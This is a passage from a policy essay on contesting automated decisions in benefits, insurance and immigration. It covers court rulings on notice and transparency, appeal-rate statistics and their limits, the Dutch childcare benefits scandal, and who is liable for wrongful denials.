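The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation was undermining these protections. Programmers who translate a policy into code can change the policy without the public consultation that new rules normally require. One of her examples was Colorado, where programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the benefits system. Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that agencies could include them in the notice. She also wanted hearing officers to explain how far they had relied on the computer, and agencies to release their source code and test it. Most of what courts have since ordered appears in her article.

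### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho sets a yearly budget for each adult with a developmental disability who receives Medicaid care at home or in the community. An assessor fills in a form about needs such as feeding and toileting, and software converts the answers into dollars. For one claimant, the software started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other adjustments.

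In July 2011 the state changed the weights in its formula, stopped counting the need for help with mobility, and cut the starting figure from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75 when it added living situation as a factor. Many people's budgets fell that autumn. Their letters named the assessment and gave a new total, but didn't explain the reduction. The ACLU of Idaho, which represented the claimants, says in its summary *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state called the reasons "trade secrets" and refused to disclose the formula. Courthouse News reported the same allegation from the claimants' complaint, which argued that federal law required the state to open its method to public inspection.

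The claimants sued in January 2012, and within about two weeks a judge ordered the state to restore their services. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld a later order that protected everyone in the programme until the state sent adequate notices. The state had argued that a lower budget took nothing away until the state refused a particular service, and that anyone could seek the money on appeal. The court answered that the budget already capped what a person could receive, and that people need the notice to prepare for an appeal. The notice must give reasons "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense".

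The state's drafts show how hard such a notice can be to write. The 2012 draft came with the budget calculation and the completed assessment, which covered the data and factors, but the judge rejected it because it did not explain why the budget had changed. He rejected a second draft for the same reason. The third had a box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) found this inadequate too. If the assessor had relied on someone's remark that a man now dressed himself better, the man would not know who had made the remark or how to answer it. The judge suggested separate boxes, with a space to explain how the assessor had verified the change.

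When the claimants' lawyers examined how the state had built the tool, they found a larger problem that even a perfect letter would not have revealed. The state had started with 3,512 records, but so many contained errors or gaps that its software could use only 733. One of the state's managers estimated that about 15 percent of participants might need more than the tool gave them. The judge ruled that the tool's unreliability violated due process in its own right, and ordered the state to work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. In a settlement, the state agreed to let the public inspect and copy its budget methods.

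The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* estimates that the court orders restored about $30 million a year in care for a class of about 4,000 people.

### An explanation under European law

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also disclosed a score that suggested her credit was very good.

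In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions, based on the GDPR's promise of "meaningful information about the logic involved". Since the SCHUFA ruling, such decisions can include a score that another company relies on heavily. A firm must explain how it actually used a person's data to reach the result, in a form that person can understand. A complex formula does not satisfy this duty, and neither does a detailed description of every step, but a firm cannot refuse to explain a process because it is complex. The court added that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result.

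The firm also cited trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. The judges held that it must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the woman's and decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally refused access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The ruling does not allow such a blanket rule, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

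A benefit claimant has to ask for this explanation, and the GDPR gives the institution a month to respond, or up to three months in complex cases. If she has 28 days to appeal, the explanation may arrive after the deadline. She is much better off when the reasons come with the denial.

### The source code of Spain's electricity discount

In Spain, a low-income household can apply for a discount on its electricity bill, and a government program called BOSCO determines whether it qualifies. The electricity company enters the household's details, and the program returns a green or red flag, which the company must follow. When the flag is red because the household does not meet the conditions, neither the company nor the applicant learns which one it failed. Spain's data protection authority has classed this as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

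Civio, a foundation that monitors public bodies, said it had found errors in how the program treated widows and large families. It asked for the source code to compare the program with the law. The ministry provided other technical information but withheld the code, citing intellectual property and, later, security. Two lower courts agreed with the ministry.

In September 2025, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) from the Tribunal Supremo, Spain's highest ordinary court, overturned those rulings and ordered the ministry to hand over the code. The court accepted that copyright covers the program but reasoned that copyright exists mainly to let creators recover their investment in a market, whereas the state had written this program to carry out its own law. Confidentiality terms or a ban on reuse could limit any harm.

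The government's experts warned that revealing source code makes any program's security weaknesses more serious. The judges replied that if this general risk justified withholding code, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public system. They noted that outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses early, and that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app. They considered a functional description of BOSCO insufficient because it did not let anyone check the program's actual instructions against the legal conditions.

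This ruling is consistent with the one on Dun & Bradstreet, in which a formula did not count as an explanation, because the two requests came from different parties for different purposes. A woman who wants a phone contract needs to know what went wrong in her case. Civio wanted to know whether the program applied the law correctly to everybody, and a summary written by the ministry would be of little use for that. A widow with a red flag still needs a letter naming the condition she failed, which Civio's access to the code does not give her.

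Civio won access to the code but wrote in its management report that it still did not have the code at the end of 2025.

### A roof photographed from the air

Many home insurers buy photographs of roofs taken from planes, drones or satellites, and software rates each roof's condition. An insurer may then decline to renew the policy. To contest this, a homeowner has to rely on insurance law, because the US Constitution's due process rules apply to public agencies and generally not to private insurers.

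In April 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that a California insurer, CSAA, had dropped a homeowner because of aerial photographs of her roof and would not let her see them. She paid for an inspection, which found that the roof had another ten years of life, but the insurer did not reconsider. If she had known what the insurer thought the photographs showed, she might have spent her money better.

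An insurer's photograph may predate a new roof or show the house next door, and software can mistake shade, moss or staining for damage. To check for these errors, the owner needs the image, the date it was taken, a mark on the part of the roof that caused concern, and the standard the insurer applied. She also needs to know what evidence would reverse the denial, such as a roofer's report or a receipt for repairs, and she needs enough time to get it. If the letter gives only "roof condition" as the reason, she can't tell whether she needs to replace the roof or supply a better photograph.

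American requirements differ by state, and many are older than the technology. California insurers must give at least 75 days' notice of a non-renewal, state the reason, and explain that the owner can ask the state insurance department to review the matter. A separate California law lets the owner request the specific reasons for an adverse underwriting decision and the personal information that supports them. But that law defines personal information in terms of things like a person's character, finances and health, so an insurer could argue that a picture of roof shingles falls outside it.

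The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on AI, which about half the states have adopted, is broader but vaguer. It calls for insurers to have procedures for telling consumers that AI systems are in use and for giving them "appropriate levels of information". None of these provisions clearly requires an insurer to send the owner a dated photograph, though doing so would probably cost almost nothing and resolve many disputes before an in-person inspection.

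### Gaming, trade secrets and unreadable formulas

Institutions worry that people who know the rules will game them. A claimant who learns that "every day" earns four more points than "some days" has a reason to exaggerate. The publisher of an assessment booklet that Idaho used argued in court that secrecy prevented "teaching to the test" and that copying would cost it sales. The state let claimants look at the booklet but not copy it, and would not allow it at hearings. The judge found that a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and that nobody could prove a scoring error without the pages that showed it. He favoured disclosing only the necessary pages, under an order limiting their use. The same argument came up over another assessment tool, and a second judge held that barring claimants from its manual throughout the process "defies logic", according to the ACLU of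 Idaho.

The seriousness of the risk depends on what the model measures. A date of birth or payroll record is hard to fake. Pain and the need for help at home are easier to exaggerate, but the institution can ask for evidence, such as a carer's diary, instead of hiding the question. Secrecy also does little to protect honest claimants, since anyone with an experienced adviser will learn the scoring anyway. The objection is strongest for fraud flags. An agency can reasonably conceal the pattern that prompted an investigation while the investigation is under way. Once it stops a payment or demands money back, the person needs to see the evidence for that step, though not necessarily every signal the model uses.

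A claimant rarely needs the formula, so trade secrets are less of an obstacle than they first appear. Yang's proposed notices would not include source code, and the home-care letter above reveals nothing that a competitor could sell. When someone does need the inner workings, the courts in Idaho, Luxembourg and Madrid found ways to examine or share them while limiting harm to the owner.

Even an institution with a weak claim to secrecy can keep its method hidden for years. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed the woman an explanation or a proper reason for withholding it, but more than five years later the case was going back to a Vienna court, which would decide what the firm must do. Civio complained about BOSCO's code in 2018, almost seven years before it won. The Idaho claimants suffered less from the delay because a judge restored their care while the argument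 continued. Public agencies can avoid much of this delay by buying a model only if the vendor agrees to disclosure in appeals.

The remaining objection is that explanations mean nothing to ordinary readers. There is good evidence for this in Idaho, where a service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. The department expected guardians and support teams to help them, but almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and nobody could claim payment specifically for time spent on an appeal. Adding pages of weights to the notices would have achieved little.

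The judge required a better letter and ordered the state to plan how every participant would have a suitable representative, committed to helping, before it confirmed a cut. The letter should then be short enough for the claimant and precise enough for the representative, with the full calculation available to anyone who wants to check it. Publishing a method likewise helps only if experts can use it to reproduce a result, and Australia's Ombudsman doubted that they could for home care.

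An explanation that is easy to read can also be false. Dun & Bradstreet's account of "equal weighting" was simple, but it did not fit the refusal. An adviser can test a counterfactual by asking the institution to enter the changed answer and run the model again, which she cannot do with a general description. Suppose the institution writes to a woman that she would have received level 3 if she lived alone. If the software still returns level 2 with that answer entered, the explanation was wrong and the woman has evidence for her appeal.

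## What appeals correct and what they miss

A denial letter that gives reasons helps only the claimants who appeal, and most do not. In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, up from 7.5 percent in 2019. The insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials they reconsidered.

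The data don't show what share of all denials are wrong. The 80.7 percent applies only to denials that were appealed, and the other 88.5 percent weren't necessarily correct just because nobody contested them.

### Who appeals and who wins

A federal rule now requires more American insurers to publish their reversal rates. For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care, and 43 percent in the federally run marketplace where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act. The Medicare Advantage figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so its drop from 2024 does not necessarily mean that the reversal rate fell.

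Medicare Advantage may have the highest rate because every denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The federal health department's Inspector General has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review their denials carefully on appeal. The other two programmes have no automatic outside medical review.

The rule requires insurers to report percentages but not counts, so nobody can tell from these figures how many people appealed. An insurer that reports a reversal rate of 0 percent need not say whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

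Appeals are much rarer when the dispute is over a bill for past treatment. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million denied claims from doctors and hospitals in the plans' networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about 3 in 1,000. Patients won a little over a third of these appeals. KFF says insurers upheld 66 percent of the appealed denials, though its counts work out to 63 percent.

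In Britain, people with a long-term disability can claim Personal Independence Payment (PIP). Officials award it using points for the help claimants need with everyday tasks. Claimants appealed 7 percent of the 3.6 million initial decisions that followed an assessment between 2021 and 2025, and tribunals overturned 65 percent of those they heard, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). Tribunals overturned 67 percent of the PIP decisions they heard from April to June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

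Many corrections happen before a hearing. Claimants must ask DWP to reconsider before they can appeal, and this changed the award in 16 percent of completed cases. Once claimants had appealed, DWP changed the award before the hearing in 19 percent of appeals. Based on the published percentages, these two steps changed roughly 160,000 awards, while tribunals changed about 110,000.

### What the rates can prove

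Let *r* be the share of denials that people appeal and *q* the share of those appeals that succeed. Assume for now that appeals always reach the right answer, so that they reverse every wrongful denial they consider and no others. Appeals then show that a share *rq* of all denials was wrong. They reveal nothing about the remaining 1 − *r*, which could all be right or all be wrong. The wrongful share of all denials, *W*, therefore lies in this range:

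*rq* ≤ *W* ≤ *rq* + (1 − *r*)

For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the lower limit is 9 percent (0.115 × 0.807) and the upper limit is 98 percent (0.093 + 0.885).

| Denials | Appealed (*r*) | Reversed (*q*) | Possible wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing-facility admission, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
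| Marketplace claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% to 99.8% |
| nH Predict denials, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% to almost 100% |

The width of the range is always 1 − *r*, so it depends only on the share of people who appeal. A higher success rate raises both limits by the same amount.

The last row comes from the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurers, explains that the widely quoted "90% error rate" is the complaint's figure for the share of challenged denials that were reversed. If only 2 patients in 1,000 appealed, that figure provides almost no information about the other 998.

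The nursing-facility row comes from HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which covered 19 insurers. For denials issued by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, the reversal rate was 97 percent. The Inspector General concluded that some patients were at first refused care they needed, and that the rate raised concerns about denials nobody appealed. The figures support little more than that, and they may not apply to other kinds of care, because insurers refuse some kinds far more often. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that the 19 insurers refused 12 percent of requests for nursing-facility admission, while the three largest refused between 71 and 80 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals.

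### Why the people who appeal are not typical

Two insurers with the same appeal and reversal rates can differ enormously in how often they are wrong. In this invented example, each issues 1,000 denials:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 200 | 700 |
| Wrongful denials appealed | 80 (40%) | 80 (11%) |
| Correct denials appealed | 40 (5%) | 40 (13%) |
| Appeal rate | 12% | 12% |
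| Reversal rate | 67% | 67% |

Insurer A's patients are good at telling when they have a case, perhaps because their doctors encourage strong appeals and discourage weak ones. At insurer B, whether a patient appeals has little to do with the merits and may depend on whether a relative has time to help.

According to KFF, people in traditional Medicare in 2022 appealed 19.6 percent of refusals of non-emergency ambulance transport and won 26.3 percent of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5 percent of refusals of medical equipment, such as artificial limbs and powered wheelchairs, but won 63.9 percent of those appeals. The stronger cases were evidently not the ones people appealed most often. The Inspector General found that insurers refused 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent from everyone else. Many nursing-home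 residents would struggle to appeal, even with a strong case.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked the required documents. If a doctor forgot to attach a scan for a patient who qualified, the denial was wrongful in its effect. But no model or reviewer could have determined this from the file, and retraining the model would not help. An insurer may also reverse a denial because fighting a small claim costs more than paying it. Nobody can tell which explanation applies without reading the files, and insurers do not have to publish their reasons for reversals.

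### The audit that would narrow the range

To learn about the 88.5 percent of denials that nobody appealed, an auditor can draw a random sample of them after the appeal deadline and have qualified people decide each case again without seeing the first outcome. If clinicians reassessed 400 such files from Medicare Advantage and found that 80 of the patients, or 20 percent, should have had the care, the true figure for unappealed denials would probably be between 16 and 24 percent, allowing for chance. The wrongful share of all denials would then be between about 24 and 30 percent, compared with a possible range of 9 to 98 percent without the sample.

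The clinicians should judge each file twice, first on the information the insurer had at the time and then after calling the patient's doctor for anything missing. The first judgement measures how well the insurer decided, and the second measures how many people went without something they qualified for.

The Inspector General audited a sample of 2019 denials in roughly this way and found that 13 percent met original Medicare's criteria, according to WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026). Patients appealed 7.5 percent of denials that year and won just over 80 percent of the time, so insurers reversed about 6 percent of all denials. If the auditors would have judged all the reversed denials wrong, another 7 percent of all denials were wrong but never appealed, which is about 8 percent of the unappealed ones. If instead every reversal rested on new documents,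 all the wrong denials that the auditors found would have been among the unappealed ones, and about 14 percent of unappealed denials would have been wrong.

An estimated 8 to 14 percent of unappealed denials were wrong, far below the 80 percent reversal rate on appeal. If the same share was wrong in 2024, insurers still refused care that Medicare should have covered roughly 300,000 to 500,000 times. The estimate is rough because the audit used a small sample and insurers' practices have changed since 2019.

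### Why most people do not appeal

Many people do not know that they can appeal. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40 percent of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51 percent were unsure. Only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal. Vague denial letters make appealing harder, because people who can't tell why they were denied have no obvious argument to make.

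Appealing also takes effort from people who often have little to spare. A patient may have to get records from two hospitals, find the insurer's criteria and persuade a busy doctor to write a letter, all while having chemotherapy. For a small bill, giving up can be sensible. If an appeal over a $350 blood test has an even chance of success, it is worth $175 on average, or about $22 an hour if it takes eight hours. But an insurer that wrongly refuses 100,000 such bills keeps $35 million if no one appeals. Appeals therefore do least to restrain the small, numerous denials that institutions are most likely to automate.

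More people drop out at each further stage. In Britain, only 34 percent of claimants who completed the compulsory reconsideration of an initial PIP decision went on to lodge an appeal, although about two in three hearings end in the claimant's favour. When insurers in the American marketplace upheld a denial, people sought outside review only 4 percent of the time. After two refusals from the same institution, claimants may reasonably expect a third, but they are often wrong.

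Medicare Advantage avoids some of this loss by automatically sending denials upheld on the first appeal to the outside reviewer, but the patient still has to make that first appeal. In *AI-Generated Denials*, Ziegler proposes that the federal Medicare agency require more specific denial letters and work with partner organisations that can teach people how to appeal.

### Winning too late

An appeal can succeed too late to prevent harm. Carol Clemens, a plaintiff in the UnitedHealth suit, was ten days into a stay in a nursing facility when her insurer notified her in December 2023 that it would stop paying. According to the complaint, which Ziegler recounts, she could not walk without help or eat solid food. She appealed at once, and the insurer rejected it a day later. She went home on 3 January because nobody would pay for her to stay, fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed.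 After the injury, a ruling in her favour could still cover her bills, which had passed $16,000.

A gap of a few weeks in regular treatment can also do harm. Margaret Hvatum, a 70-year-old with a rare immune deficiency, changed insurers at the start of 2026, and the new one refused to cover the antibody medicine she had relied on for more than a decade. HealthDay's *She Struggled To Get A Lifesaving Drug* (2026) reports that she missed several weekly doses, developed an infection and spent a night in hospital. The insurer then refused to pay the hospital bill of more than $18,000.

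British benefit appeals are far slower. Appeals that tribunals closed between April and June 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average. At the end of June, 129,000 were still open, 63 percent more than a year earlier. At that quarter's pace, the tribunals would need about a year to clear the backlog even if nobody else appealed.

Continuing benefits until an appeal ends can reduce the harm of delay. Suppose that 100 people appeal against a cut of five hours of home care a week, that each appeal takes 37 weeks, and that 60 of them win. If the cut takes effect at once, the 60 winners miss a total of 11,100 hours of care. Back pay can't replace the help with washing and eating that they needed during those weeks. If the care continues, the agency provides 7,400 hours to the 40 people who lose. Continuing care does less harm unless an hour given wrongly is at least one and a half times as bad as an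 hour withheld wrongly, which few people would argue.

Continuing payment during an appeal also gives the agency a reason to settle it quickly, whereas an agency that has already stopped paying saves money while the appeal waits. One drawback is that some people will appeal just to postpone a justified cut. Agencies can discourage this by reclaiming the money from those who lose, as US states may do in Medicaid, but the threat of debt is likely to deter people with good cases too. Continued payment also doesn't help new applicants, such as a cancer patient waiting for a first operation, because they have no existing payment to continue.

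### A fresh decision or a check of the sum

Appeal bodies also differ in what they may reconsider. Some hear new evidence, decide for themselves what the person is entitled to and replace the original decision with their own. Others check only whether the institution applied its method correctly to the facts it had recorded.

The tribunal in the home-care example made a fresh decision, so it could find that the woman needed help with washing every day. A reviewer who only checked the calculation would have added up the same six answers, got 62 again and dismissed her appeal.

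| Error | Fresh decision on the merits | Check that the model was applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the sum | Corrected | Corrected |
| Wrong data | Corrected, if the claimant can prove the fact | Missed, unless the check covers the facts |
| Wrong rule | Corrected, if the appeal body may question the rule | Missed |
| Wrong prediction | Corrected for that person | Missed |
| Wrong target | Perhaps corrected for that person | Missed |

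Internal reviews are often of the narrower kind, especially when the law binds the reviewer to the model's result, as it appears to in Australian aged care. A visa case shows how little such a review can achieve. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes the case of Mr D, who lived in Australia on a temporary visa while he sought protection. One division of a tribunal set aside the refusal of his application and sent the application back to the Department of Home Affairs. A second division then said it had no jurisdiction over him because the first had already dealt with his case. Staff recorded only that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. Software treated this as meaning that he had never made a valid appeal, and it cancelled his visa in October 2023.

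Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision, which contained all the information needed to identify the mistake. The department told him to apply for a new visa, then rejected two applications as invalid. It based one rejection partly on the fact that nobody had revoked the cancellation, which was true only because the department had not checked whether the cancellation was lawful. His employer had suspended him, and his family lost its only income for more than two months before a third application succeeded. The department later agreed to apologise and to tell him how to claim compensation.

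This was not a benefits case, but the same thing can happen to anyone whose reviewer starts from the computer's record. The Ombudsman advises agencies to accept that an automated output could be wrong and to check it when someone raises a serious question.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents could appeal demands for repayment to independent courts, which had the power to overturn them. For years this did not help most parents, because the courts read the law as strictly as the tax administration did.

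The Dutch tax administration runs a state scheme that pays part of the cost of childcare, from about a third for the richest parents to 96 percent for the poorest. Parents must pay the rest. A 2005 law that reorganised such benefits had no hardship clause to allow exceptions when the rules produced an unreasonable result. In 2013 the broadcaster RTL revealed that a gang had helped Bulgarian migrants collect benefits they did not qualify for. Parliament demanded tougher action against fraud, and the government set up special teams to pursue it.

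The administration chose parents to scrutinize in more than one way. From 2013 it used a learned model to score applications for the risk that they were incorrect, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and staff did not see why a particular application had scored highly. Separately, a fraud team investigated whole childcare agencies and treated their customers as suspects. In its best-known case, officials visited sixteen childminders linked to an agency in Eindhoven and found no evidence of fraud. In April 2014 the administration nevertheless classed 317 of the agency's customers as fraudsters, almost all of whom had dual nationality. The team assumed that 80 percent of such parents were guilty, but the administration had no figures to support this.

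The size of the demands ruined families. Under the strict reading of the law, a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the cost was entitled to nothing. Suppose childcare cost €10,000 a year, the state paid €9,000 of it, and a mother paid €600 of the €1,000 she owed. If the €9,600 actually paid were treated as the cost, she would be entitled to 90 percent of it, or €8,640, and would have to return €360. In such cases the administration demanded all €9,000 back. About 8,000 parents lost their whole benefit over small mistakes such as a missing signature or an undeclared change in income.

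Parents whom the administration marked as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence also lost access to the normal repayment plan. Under that plan, people made payments for two years, kept enough to live on and had the remaining debt written off. Without it, a family could owe tens of thousands of euros indefinitely.

Parents appealed, but the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, repeatedly ruled that the law required full repayment. In October 2019 it reversed its position, although Parliament had not rewritten the relevant law, and held that the administration could consider whether a demand was proportionate. If the later reading was right, many of the earlier rulings had upheld unlawful demands.

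This contradicts the assumption behind the range of possible wrongful denials, which is that every failed appeal was a correct denial. Under that assumption, a court that applied the wrong test would have made the Dutch scheme look accurate. An audit that used the court's reading of the law would have made the same mistake. Someone has to question the legal standard as well as the files to find such an error.

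People outside the courts questioned the policy. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 parents in the Eindhoven case and recommended compensation, and an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, warned that the administration was acting wrongly. The policy changed only after press reports from September 2018 onwards, pressure in parliament and the court's reversal. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the affair had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021.

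By then the administration was estimated to have wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019. The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, with more for those who could show larger losses, and cancelled many of their debts. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021, partly for its use of nationality data. By 2025 the state had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims, and many were still waiting for officials to assess their full losses.

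### AI on both sides of an appeal

Software that drafts appeal letters is meant to reduce the effort of appealing. Amy Smith, a Kentucky teacher with a rare bile duct cancer, hoped for a liver transplant, which she called her only chance of a cure. Her insurer paid for months of tests to see whether she was eligible, then refused the operation several times. She won approval with help from Claimable, a company that uses AI to help write appeals, and received the transplant in May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). One success can't show that the AI made the difference, since many patients win without it. To find out, a patients' group could offer such a tool to a randomly chosen half of the people who ask it for help, and compare how many in each half appeal and win.

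If these tools cut the time an appeal takes from eight hours to twenty minutes, even the denial of a $350 blood test becomes worth appealing. More appeals would also narrow the range of estimates for the share of denials that are wrongful. If people appealed half of all denials and won 60 percent of those appeals, the wrongful share would lie between 30 and 80 percent, which is still wide but much narrower than 9 to 98 percent. Reversal rates might fall as more people with weaker cases appealed, and an insurer could present the drop as an improvement in its decisions even if they had not changed.

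The tools can produce letters with invented symptoms or studies, which may cause a good case to fail, so the patient or doctor needs to check every fact. A large increase in polished letters would also push insurers and agencies to answer with their own software. British tribunals received 55 percent more social security appeals in April to June 2026 than a year earlier but closed only 9 percent more, so they are under pressure to decide faster, whether or not AI contributed to the rise.

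Nevada plans to use AI to draft its rulings on unemployment appeals. Faster rulings would shorten the wait for people with no income. But an appeal is useful mainly because it does not repeat the errors of the first decision. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 100 people and all of them appeal. A referee who works independently and misses one error in five leaves 20 people wrongly refused. If the AI tends to misread the same documents the same way the agency did, and the referee follows its drafts, the referee might miss four errors in five and leave 80 people wrongly refused.

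Nevada can measure speed most easily, but speed can't distinguish between these outcomes. The state could have referees write a random sample of rulings without seeing a draft, and compare how often claimants win with and without the software. It could also check how often the next level of appeal overturns each kind of ruling, although that rate would again depend on which claimants had the energy to appeal a second time.

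## Who is liable for a wrongful denial

An appeal can restore a benefit, but it rarely compensates the claimant for harm suffered in the meantime. If the woman in the home-care example had fallen in the bath and broken her hip during the months before her hearing, the tribunal could have restored her hours but probably could not have compensated her for the injury. To get compensation, she would usually have had to work out who might be liable and sue them.

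### Many hands, and the nearest one

Legislators set the home-care budget. Managers chose the cut-off of 65 points, the vendor wrote the software, an assessor picked "help on some days", and a reviewer confirmed the result. In other schemes, a data supplier adds an old address or a stranger's debt. Each can blame another with some justification, since the vendor built what the agency ordered, the managers relied on the assessor's answers, and the reviewer saw only a total. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find anyone who is responsible in the ordinary sense.

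In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest human, even though that person had little control over what the system did. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. Much of the blame fell on them, although automation had given them little practice in doing this.

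Plaintiffs in the United States have mostly sued institutions rather than individual reviewers. In the 31 lawsuits and reported harms that Mansi and Riedl examined, nobody brought a claim against a physician over a decision made with an AI tool. Insurers tend to defend themselves by arguing that a reviewing doctor made the decision. This still leaves the doctor exposed, because the more fully an insurer attributes a denial to her, the more she may have to answer for if it turns out that she never opened the file.

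American claimants have several legal routes, which differ in who pays and in what the payment leaves out.

| Route | What someone must prove | Who pays | What often stays unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional claim against a state | The state took property without a fair procedure | Taxpayers | Losses of people who missed the deadline |
| Civil rights claim against officials and vendors | Each defendant's own part in the violation | The official, often with state help, or the vendor | Harm that nobody can trace to one defendant |
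| Contract and good faith | The insurer broke a promise in the policy | The insurer | Harm from a denial that broke no promise |
| Federal benefit-plan law | The administrator broke the plan's terms or its duties to members | The administrator or the plan | Injury caused by going without care |
| Action by a regulator | The company broke the rules the regulator enforces | The company | Whatever the settlement omits |

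### Michigan's constitution and a $20 million settlement

Michigan's unemployment agency used the MiDAS system to accuse claimants of fraud, usually wrongly, and then took their wages and tax refunds. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants sued the agency itself in state court, arguing that it had taken their property without the fair procedure that Michigan's constitution guarantees.

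They first had to show that they had sued in time, because claimants had only six months to give notice of a claim like this. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six months began when the state took the money, rather than when it sent its accusation. Under that rule, two of the three named plaintiffs had met the deadline, but the third had missed it.

No statute required the state to pay damages, so the larger question was whether it had to pay them at all. In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that people can recover money when the state violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The dissenters thought the legislature should decide when taxpayers must pay. They had a point about democratic control of public money, but the right would have little practical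 force if the legislature never provided a remedy.

The state settled that October for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in early 2024, more than eight years after the suit began. The settlement averaged roughly $6,700 for each of about 3,000 people, before legal fees. That might cover the interest on a seized tax refund, but it would do much less for someone who had gone bankrupt or lost a home. A constitutional claim also holds only the institution liable, so neither the managers who approved MiDAS nor the companies that built it contributed to the settlement.

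### Vendors and officials in *Cahoo v. SAS*

Other Michigan claimants went to federal court, where state agencies are generally immune from claims for damages. In *Cahoo v. SAS* they therefore sued several agency officials and three companies that had worked on the project: SAS Institute, Fast Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. A federal statute lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting on a state's behalf, which can include a contractor closely involved in the state's work. Officials have an extra protection called qualified immunity, so they pay damages only if they violated a right that was already clearly established.

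In 2019 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled against the officials, holding that the allegations, if true, showed that they had violated a clearly established right to notice and a hearing. But the claimants later had to support their allegations with evidence about particular defendants. In 2023 the same court ruled against the claimants, and the litigation ended without a finding of liability against the officials or the vendors.

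The two Michigan cases arose from the same software and the same false accusations. Claimants recovered money when they could sue the agency as a whole, but failed when they had to connect each official or company to the violation. This fits the problem of many hands, although differences between state and federal law also contributed to the outcomes.

### UnitedHealth's promise that doctors decide

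Gene Lokken's estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth over nH Predict, the tool that estimated how long patients would need care. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

UnitedHealth asked the judge, John Tunheim, to dismiss the case. Medicare patients must normally finish a four-level appeals process before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the end so that no case could reach a court. Tunheim had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true. He excused the plaintiffs from finishing the appeals process because it was apparently impossible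 for them to do so.

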